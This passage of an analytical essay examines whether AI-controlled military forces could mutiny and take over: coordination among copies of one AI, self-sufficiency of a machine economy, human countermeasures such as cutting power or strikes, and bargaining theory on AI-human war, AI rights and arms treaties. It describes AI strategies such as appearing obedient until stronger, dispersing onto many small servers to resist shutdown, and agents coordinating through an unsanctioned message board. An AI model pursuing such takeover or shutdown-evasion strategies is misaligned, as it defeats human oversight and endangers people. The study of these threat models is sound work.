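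Karnofsky replied that researchers don't agree that such powerful inspection methods will exist. He added that his essay asked only whether AIs could defeat humanity if they tried. The reader answered that the objection would hold even if inspection were hard, as long as trust between AIs and human oversight of AIs tended to be hard or easy together.

The reader's point seems right for AIs from different makers but weaker for copies of one AI. If copies share the same motives, each can predict what the others will do without reading their code or sending them a message. People can study a copy too, but they have to think of the situation in which it would rebel and then make the test convincing. A mutiny by a whole army is therefore easiest to imagine when the army runs on a single AI. Buying from several developers would help against both this and secret loyalties.

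Separating AIs from each other may not stop them from coordinating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

Shulman thinks that training makes a conspiracy much harder for AIs than for people. A human plotter can keep quiet or do a job badly, but developers keep adjusting an AI towards the answers that people rate highest. They can ask it for evidence of plotting or for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, and an AI that hides what it knows scores worse than one that reveals it. He told Patel that no human coup or revolution had faced this difficulty. But the protection lasts only while people control the computers and can tell good answers from bad ones. Shulman still put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, an estimate that includes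 AI far beyond human level.

Another reader of Cold Takes pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed, and that billions of AIs would need some sort of government to coordinate them, which people could try to disrupt. But most slaves who rebelled had few weapons and faced an army that did not join them, whereas the Mamluks were slaves who made up the army. The Mamluks were also few enough to agree on a plan. That would be harder for machines spread across many units and bases, unless most of them were copies of one another.

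### Whether they could keep running without people

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human suddenly died. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the AIs would first have to maintain and replace their existing power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make these into chips and build new power stations.

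In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, disagree by decades about when AI might stop needing humans. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years. He bases this partly on small delivery robots that he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier, which seemed about to spread everywhere but still haven't. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people.

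After a mutiny, the AIs would need electricity first. At the rate Nvidia measured, a million of today's cheaper agents would use about 17 megawatts, before cooling. Diesel generators could supply this with about three road tankers of fuel a day. A million agents running on the best current models would need 35 to 180 tankers a day. Robots could plausibly drive three tankers a day along a guarded road, but 180 would give guerrillas many more targets. Most rich countries that import oil hold at least 90 days' worth of net imports in reserve, which could last a small machine economy for years. But stored diesel deteriorates after about a year unless it is treated, and crude oil is useless without a refinery.

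Chips would last longer than fuel. One reader of Cold Takes suggested that AIs could wait 30 years before making their own chips. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, about a fifth would still work by then. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each AI needs, a fifth of the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could run nearly 70 million AIs, more than all the soldiers and police in the world today. The mutineers would probably hold only some of the surviving chips, but they would need only a small share to run an army of a million machines.

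Replacing the chips is much harder. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies can make money by training AIs to do these specialists' jobs, so the AIs may have the knowledge before any conflict starts. Cotra also suggests that AIs may be good enough at experimenting to do the work badly at first and improve. This second reply is less convincing for human-level AI, because Lee's survivors also have human-level ability, although AIs could make many more attempts at once.

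Robots would also have to repair each other. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are held back mainly by limited intelligence, while Lee suspects that their hands, batteries and short working lives also hold them back. If a million robots each worked for a week before breaking down, and each repair took another robot a day, about 250,000 would be broken or doing repairs at any time. They would also need a constant supply of spare motors and joints.

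Mining is less urgent because a ruined economy contains a lot of scrap metal, but it is a serious long-term problem because the work is spread over the whole world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, Lee says, somebody has to be there to do the last 1 per cent of the work that machines can't do. The same applies to climbing telephone poles or crawling under floors to connect cables.

Guesses about how many bodies this would take range from thousands to tens of millions. The Cold Takes reader thought a million robots would probably be enough, and was imagining something like the economy of one city after a disaster, with backups of everything in case a hurricane flooded the robot factory. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation that keeps growing would need millions of bodies, of which perhaps only thousands would have to be human. Lee thinks AIs would need tens of millions of people to run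 a society, but could do it by directing them through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

These guesses differ largely because they refer to economies of different sizes. Mutinous AIs would need only the smallest of these economies to outlast a war of two or three years, so a million capable robots might be enough. With an economy that small, the AIs would get weaker every year until they could make motors and chips. If humanoid robot production doubled each year from its 2025 level, the total built would pass a million in 2031, though today's robots couldn't do most of the work. People would have their own reasons to build better ones. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost.

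AIs could also force people to work. Planned Obsolescence treats self-sufficiency as necessary for killing everyone, because AIs that still needed people would destroy themselves by doing so. Cotra thinks they might still take over and stay in control while people did essential physical jobs. Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war in 1944, about a quarter of its workforce, and most had not come by choice. They worked badly when they could and needed many guards, but they kept factories and farms going during a world war. Germany also had tens of millions of its own people supervising and working beside them, while mutinous AIs would have only machines and whichever humans they could win over.

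Extinction is a harder goal than conquest. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes his team's study of extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help and hide its actions for long enough, and keep going without human support. Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or a deliberately overheated climate, though both would be immensely difficult. Conquest would require none of this, because humans could lose a war even if most of them survived.

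### What people could do in response

Governments would first have to work out what was happening. An army that stopped answering might be the victim of jamming, a foreign hack or a coup. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was an AI that had already spread widely. The exercises involved hacking rather than armed robots, which would be easier to see.

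The most obvious human response would be to cut the power to the AIs' data centres. Large data centres are easy to find, and their backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. Many of the machines, especially small drones, would then have only simple onboard programs. But an automated army would probably be guarding its own data centres, and it could also spread its AIs out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of seven 80-gigabyte chips. Thousands of small servers in barracks and vehicles would be much harder to shut down than five large data centres, though an army would have to install them beforehand. For this reason, Shulman expects AIs to be most vulnerable early on, and so to start in secret if they can.

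Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three more drastic measures against an AI that has already spread around the world. Exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground would produce electromagnetic pulses that might damage electronics. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with strong pulses, and buildings would shield many computers. The pulses would probably wreck the electricity grid, which people also depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the Internet would be very difficult because it has so many alternative routes and owners. A shutdown would slow the AI's spread but wouldn't remove the AI, and people would have to fight without the Internet too. Programs designed to hunt the AI or use up its computing power are still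 speculative, and could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan before a crisis and try above all to prevent one. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, but thinks these would probably work better where the targets are known. His findings are therefore less discouraging about a mutinous army, which has bases, vehicles and fuel dumps that people can find, than about an AI hidden across the Internet. But the army also has its own radio links, so losing the public Internet might hurt its opponents more than the army.

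Strikes would work as long as the AIs needed skilled people. In May 1974, workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new power-sharing government and cut the electricity supply, while paramilitaries blocked roads. Britain had thousands of soldiers there, but the army lacked the specialists to run the power stations, and the power-sharing government fell after two weeks. AIs in revolt might be far more willing than Britain was to threaten the workers. They would also understand the work, so they could spot sabotage more easily than most armies. A strike has its best chance where the AIs need many workers, or a few whose physical work they can't replace.

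People would probably still hold nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. A nuclear strike could destroy any data centre or robot factory whose location was known, but many of these would be in the government's own country. The world's largest cluster of data centres, in Northern Virginia, is about 50 kilometres from Washington. Governments might be able to use nuclear weapons against a remote base, but would be very reluctant to use them near a city.

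Threatening the AIs with destruction might not deter them either. Shulman argued to Patel that training constantly creates and discards copies, so AIs may not care whether a particular copy survives. They might accept a war that destroyed nearly everything if a few copies survived with the equipment to rebuild industry. He acknowledged that with current technology this equipment would have to be very large. Until AIs have a much more compact version, a nuclear power can threaten the factories and power stations they need, which should deter them even if they don't mind losing copies. But the AIs might threaten cities in return, and the government might back down first.

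AIs that stayed loyal would be humans' most useful allies, because they would already be armed. In 1857 many Indian soldiers in Britain's Bengal Army mutinied. Indian soldiers in British service outnumbered British ones by at least five to one, but the armies of Bombay and Madras mostly stayed loyal, and Britain won with help from them, new recruits from Punjab and reinforcements from overseas. Britain then raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept nearly all the artillery under their control.

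In the example of 360,000 machines and 40,000 people, the human side could fight to a draw if about 45 per cent of the machines stayed loyal. That is a lot to expect if all the machines run on one AI, but much more plausible if they run on several. Other countries' forces could also intervene, unless their AIs had joined the mutiny. Shulman's scenario assumes that AIs everywhere are already disloyal, which would leave humans with neither loyal machines nor foreign help. Human-level AIs would find it hard to arrange such widespread disloyalty across rival countries that inspect their own systems and keep their networks separate.

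Humans might also fail to unite against the AIs. Shulman pointed out that most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people who hated it, and that the Spaniards later subjugated these allies too. AIs might similarly offer one country help against another, or promise a persecuted group better treatment. How easily they found allies would probably depend on how divided people already were, and on whether anyone trusted AIs that had just betrayed their commanders to keep a promise.

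### Three stages of automation

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, of how the balance might change as a country automates. It uses the same country of 50 million people and assumes that its industry is as automated as its forces and that every machine joins the mutiny. The third column gives the quality each machine would need, relative to a soldier, to fight the remaining soldiers and police to a draw under the square law.

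| Share automated | Machines and people in the force | Quality needed for a draw | How long the machines might run without human workers | Most promising human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 and 360,000 | 81 times | Days or weeks | Cut off fuel and repairs, then attack |
| 50% | 200,000 and 200,000 | Equal | Weeks or months, using stocks | Strikes, and the human half of the army |
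| 90% | 360,000 and 40,000 | About 1/80 | Perhaps years, if robots can do the repairs | Foreign forces, and the few workers still needed |

At 10 per cent, the machines could kill many people and might briefly hold a capital, but the human army would almost certainly defeat them. At 50 per cent, the fighting could go either way. If the machines were ten times as good as soldiers, they would win the first battles easily. They would still depend on human industry, so the human side could win by holding out until the machines ran short of fuel and parts.

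Half-automated industry would produce far less than half its usual output without people. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100 per cent. Combine harvesters, for example, do most of the work on a farm but can't run it alone. She calls the point at which machines could just barely manage alone "adequacy". It comes before "parity", the point at which losing the AIs would hurt a sector more than losing the people would. Suppose that keeping the machines running takes ten essential kinds of work, and that the chance of robots being able to do each kind unaided equals the share of industry that is automated. If these chances are independent, the probability that robots could do all ten is about 0.1 per cent when industry is 50 per cent automated, and about 35 per cent when it is 90 per cent automated. The real probabilities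 might be higher, because robots good enough for one kind of repair may also be good at others.

At 90 per cent, the machines would therefore have an overwhelming military advantage at first but might still need people to keep going. If the industries that supported them had once employed a million people, 100,000 would remain, and guarding them at one machine for every ten workers would take only 10,000 machines. Cotra thinks that AIs could trivially take over the world once they had reached "supremacy", the point at which people only get in the way and every country relies on an entirely automated military. A country at 90 per cent hasn't reached that point, and its safety would depend on which jobs it had left to people, because gunners and electrical engineers could do far more to stop a mutiny than press officers and chaplains could.

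## How the shift in force changes bargaining and rivalry

Most disputes between armed opponents end without a war. Each side guesses how a war would go, and they settle on terms that roughly match their guesses. People could therefore lose a great deal to an automated force even if it never fired a shot, because whoever controlled it could demand more and would usually get it. This applies to AIs in revolt bargaining with humans, and to an automated state bargaining with its neighbours.

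### Why a deal usually exists, and what can destroy it

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, since they could avoid the war and share what it would have destroyed. Suppose one side would win a war with probability *p*, the winner takes everything in dispute, which is worth 1, and each side loses *c* by fighting. War is worth *p* − *c* to the first side and 1 − *p* − *c* to its opponent. Any deal that gives the first side a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is therefore better for both sides than war. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each person between $31 and $69.

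If humans had a 0.9 chance of beating an AI force and each side would lose 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting, humans would keep at least 0.8 of that value. If their chance fell to 0.4, they would keep between 0.3 and 0.5, losing about half of their share without a battle.

The two sides can reach a deal at either set of odds, but the deal may not hold when the odds change. Suppose a country's resources are worth 1 in each of two decades, and the winner of a war keeps them from then on. Humans would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first decade but only 0.4 in the second, and each side would lose 0.1 per decade from fighting.

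1. If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in each decade, or 1.6 in total.
2. If they keep the peace, the most they can have this decade is everything, or 1.0.
3. Next decade the AIs could get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting, so they would refuse any deal that gave them less. Humans would keep at most 0.5.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 to humans, and they do better by attacking.

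This war destroys 0.4 and leaves the AIs with nothing on average. If the AIs promised to leave humans 0.7 next decade, humans would get 1.7 and the AIs 0.3, which is better for both. But nothing would hold the AIs to that promise once they could get 0.5 by fighting. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can lead to war without hatred or error, even when both sides know the odds and each other's motives perfectly. Humans would attack to avoid the peace terms they would have to accept later, even if they never expected the AIs to attack them.

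Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general rule for such cases. Bargaining fails when the rising side's power grows in one step by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. The example meets this condition because what the AIs can secure by force rises from 0 to 0.5, while the two sides would save only 0.4 by not fighting.

A slower shift is safer because it can make peace worth more to humans than attacking at once. If humans' chance of winning a war fell from 0.9 to 0.65 and then to 0.4 over three decades, attacking at once would be worth 2.4 to them and peace would be worth up to 2.5. If their chance fell straight to 0.4 after the first decade, peace would be worth at most 2.0, which is less than attacking. Limited factory capacity should help by slowing the growth of a robot army. But an army that already had a million remotely operated drones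 could turn them into AI soldiers with a software update, and its opponents might see the whole shift happen in a week.

The advantage of a surprise attack can also leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.65. With war costs of 0.1, each side would then need at least 0.55 of what is at stake to be content with peace, and those shares add up to more than the whole. Hacking and large drone salvos might create such an advantage, since both can disable an enemy before it responds. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put a high value on moving first, they worried about it only late in the crisis.

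### Bargaining with AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. He thinks bargaining would be more likely to fail than bargaining between states, partly because of power shifts. AI improves as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may come to speed up their own development. The concessions most likely to be negotiated would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AIs and winning the right to improve themselves would strengthen them, so either concession would change the terms of every later deal.

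Much of this argument concerns AIs that keep getting more capable. If they stayed at human level, their power would grow mainly with the number of machines, which rivals can roughly count. Researchers also disagree about whether sudden jumps in AI capability are real. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them disappear when testers give credit for partly correct answers.

Humans would also be building the rising power themselves, so an early attack might consist of cancelling an order for robots or recalling the ones in service. Declining powers usually lack this option, which would be far less destructive and expensive than a war. AIs that planned to rebel would therefore do best to appear obedient until they were stronger.

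Goldstein also worries that a war between AIs and humans would be hard to limit. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points. These are obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, that each side can expect the other to respect. States spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but AIs might have no civilians or cities, and many of their data centres are in human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Neither side will therefore hold back unless it expects the other to do the same.

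His remedies include separating military AIs from civilian ones and giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, whose borders both sides could recognise. He also revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for a public "price list", which might match each human city with a cluster of computers. A ruler who commanded an AI force would already have cities to lose, so this problem would arise mostly in a mutiny. Even mutinous AIs would have power stations and repair depots that people could threaten or spare.

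One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's summary on LessWrong, objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that ants trying to survive alongside people would gain little from a theory of bargaining. The objection is fair if AI becomes vastly superior to people. Goldstein deliberately leaves such AIs out, because they would lose so little in a war with humans that the model wouldn't apply. A more serious difficulty for human-level AI is that the model requires two parties that can each make and keep an agreement. No one could sign for humanity, and AIs from several makers might have no one to sign for them either.

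### Misjudging an untested force

Two sides can also fight because they disagree about who would win. If both people in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both. With costs of 0.1 each, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2. If humans put their chance at 0.7 and the AIs put theirs at 0.6, they would fight.

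Fearon points out that uncertainty alone doesn't explain why bargaining fails, because the two sides could compare what they know. They don't, because each can get better terms by hiding its weaknesses or exaggerating its strength. AI makes honest disclosure more dangerous. A government can show a rival its tanks without making them easier to destroy, but if it let the rival test a copy of its military AI, the rival might find a flaw that every copy shares.

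Goldstein adds that nobody has fought such a war before, that test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, and that AIs may analyse the same evidence differently from people. People may also assume that AIs will always be docile and so see nothing to negotiate about. An army could easily misjudge even its own machines. For example, a general who had seen the fastest Delft racing network only in simulation would have been far too confident about its real flights. Experience with an enemy doesn't always prevent such errors. Russia badly misjudged Ukraine's army in 2022 after eight years of fighting in the Donbas.

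AI might also correct some of these mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that trustworthy AI advice could make nationalistic rivals less likely to overestimate themselves. It would help less with secrets, because an adviser can't assess weapons it doesn't know about. Powell notes that mistaken estimates are better at explaining why wars start than why some last for years, because both sides learn each other's strength by fighting. A war that began because people misjudged an AI force might therefore end fairly soon, unless the balance of power was also shifting.

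### Rights for AIs as a way to make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose changing what both sides gain from peace. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. The payoffs they assign are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
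|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down or retrain them. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, since humans would have good reasons to violate it. A treaty against attacking would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

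Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, and each one leaves both sides better off. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring a side more than the 5,000 it could gain from a successful attack. Once AIs own property, fines can also deter them.

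Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded and now have less conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. With one exchange a day, trade is worth more than attack only if both sides discount the future by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7 per cent a year. Even if both sides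 are patient enough, mutual attack remains stable if each expects the other to attack, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

Automated police would also make it harder for humans to enforce contracts against AIs. Contracts hold because courts can send police to seize the property of a person who doesn't pay. If the police are AIs, a human who wins a case against an AI needs other AIs to collect the debt. Owning property could also make an armed group more ambitious. Egypt's army has a stake in stability because it owns businesses in construction, food and many other industries, yet it removed an elected president in 2013. Rights seem more promising for AIs that do office work than for AIs that hold weapons. Salib and Goldstein would prefer to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that governments could enforce a delay worldwide.

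### Which states gain

Governments could avoid many of these dangers by building fewer machines, but a government that does so has to consider its neighbours. Population has limited the size of armies because each soldier is a person who leaves the economy and whose family may mourn them. The supply of factories, metals, electricity and chips would limit an automated army instead.

Consider a poor country with 100 million people and a $200 billion economy beside a rich one with 10 million people and a $1 trillion economy. If both put 2 per cent of their people in uniform, the poor country has two million soldiers and the rich one 200,000. If instead each spends 3 per cent of its output on defence and puts half of that into robots at $50,000 each, the poor country can buy 60,000 robots a year and the rich one 300,000. The poor country's ten-to-one advantage in soldiers is replaced by a five-to-one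 disadvantage in the robots it can buy each year.

Population would matter less to military power, extending an existing trend. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that a large population can add less to a country's power than it appears to, because the people consume much of what they produce. Rich countries with few young people would gain most from automation. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, largely because fewer men were reaching conscription age. North Korea, by contrast, has more than a million soldiers but a tiny economy. Populous countries with little industry, such as Ethiopia or Pakistan, would lose some of the influence that their large populations give them.

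China would gain from its robot and drone factories, and the United States from its AI chips. The factories may matter more, because robot bodies are likely to be scarcer than AI minds. But the chips could matter more if human-level AI needed far more computing than current models do.

Countries that make neither chips nor robots would depend on suppliers who could cut them off. They might still be able to defend themselves, since a few hundred thousand cheap drones can inflict heavy losses on an invader even if they can't seize territory. Nuclear weapons would also still protect weaker states from large robot armies, unless AI found a way to disable those weapons.

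Different growth rates could produce the kind of power shift that Fearon describes. If two countries started with equal robot forces, and one force doubled every year while the other doubled every two years, the first would be nearly six times as large as the second after five years. Bostrom and Shulman expect a race for overwhelming dominance to be more likely than a damaging early attack, but add that coercion may be easy once someone has won. A rival that foresaw being coerced might strike first. Goldstein notes that Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in power. A robot factory or a chip plant could become the same kind of target.

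### Whether fewer casualties make war easier to start

In Fearon's model, when war would do less harm to the two sides, there are fewer peaceful settlements that both prefer to fighting. The table shows the effect for two evenly matched sides and for the two-decade example in which humans start with a 0.9 chance of winning.

| Cost of war to each side, per decade | Shares that both prefer to war at even odds | Attacking now pays if humans' later chance falls below |
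|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.74 |

A deal still exists at the lowest cost, but a small misjudgement or a modest shift in power is enough to destroy it.

Casualties seem to restrain democracies. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that Americans were less willing to support a war if it meant conscription. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could keep bombing Libya without congressional approval, partly because American forces faced so little risk. If robots replaced ground troops as well as pilots, governments could make the same argument about an invasion.

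A government that loses only machines has less reason to retaliate than one that loses people. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike that he said would have killed about 150 people. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which players sent drones on missions more readily than crewed aircraft, but responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Replacing soldiers with machines may therefore lead to more small clashes without an equal increase in large wars.

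Even if governments no longer risked soldiers' lives, they would still risk money, trade and their own survival, and an enemy that couldn't hurt soldiers might attack cities instead. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so casualties already do little to restrain some rulers. Robots would probably change the decisions of elected governments most, particularly about wars against countries that can't strike back.

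### Giving up AI forces

Shulman's view that renouncing AI forces would be close to disarmament depends on how many robots a country's rivals have. Suppose a rival with 50 million people could turn 1 per cent of its robots into soldiers. With one robot for every ten people, it would have 50,000 robot soldiers. Under Lanchester's square law, an army of a million humans could fight them to a draw unless each robot was more than 400 times as good as a human. With a thousand robots per person, the rival would have 500 million robot soldiers, and the same army could fight them to a draw only if each human was 250,000 times as good as a robot. Giving up AI forces is therefore a realistic option now and for some time to come, but not in the world Shulman describes.

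A treaty banning military robots would offer limited protection, because a country could comply and still convert civilian robots quickly. Countries also tend to leave such agreements when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after Russia invaded Ukraine. In his interview with Patel, Shulman said the great powers would need to credibly assure each other that they weren't racing ahead.

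Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely operated drone may look like an autonomous one, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using AI inspectors. An AI could examine a rival's computers, report whether it had found a violation and then erase everything else it had seen. Both countries could read its code beforehand. Such inspections would let governments prove some things about their forces without revealing how to defeat them.

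They also propose "treaty bots", AIs that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. In the two-decade example, a treaty bot could force the stronger side to leave humans 0.7, which would make peace worth more than war to both. Both parties would have to understand the bot well enough to be sure the other hadn't hidden a "Trojan horse" in it. If one party had much weaker engineers, it could design the bot and let the other party inspect it, but its engineers might not be able to build a good enough one. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level AI, and that the bots would make agreements easier to enforce but not necessarily easier to reach.

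A treaty bot would also need weapons, though perhaps not many, or someone willing to act on its reports. If two countries had 100,000 machines each and the bot commanded 20,000 more of equal quality, it could join whichever country was attacked. Under the square law, the defenders would win with about 66,000 machines left. But both countries would have to live beside an army that neither controlled. If one of them hacked the bot, or if the bot misjudged who had broken the treaty, its machines would give the wrong side the advantage.

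### The decision in Geneva

Existing diplomacy is much less ambitious. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but the governments didn't decide whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

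Even a binding treaty might not affect the balance of power much. Rules that required human judgement over each attack would slow the move from remotely operated to autonomous weapons, but a country could still build as many machines as it liked. A limit on numbers would address power shifts more directly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set such a limit by fixing the ratio of large warships among the main powers, but Japan stopped observing it in the 1930s, when it wanted a larger fleet.

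Rules for war may also not apply to the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it. A similar exception for autonomous weapons would let a government use machines against its own citizens that it couldn't use against a foreign army. The experts' text is due in late 2028, about a year after the Pentagon plans to open its Autonomous Warfare Command.
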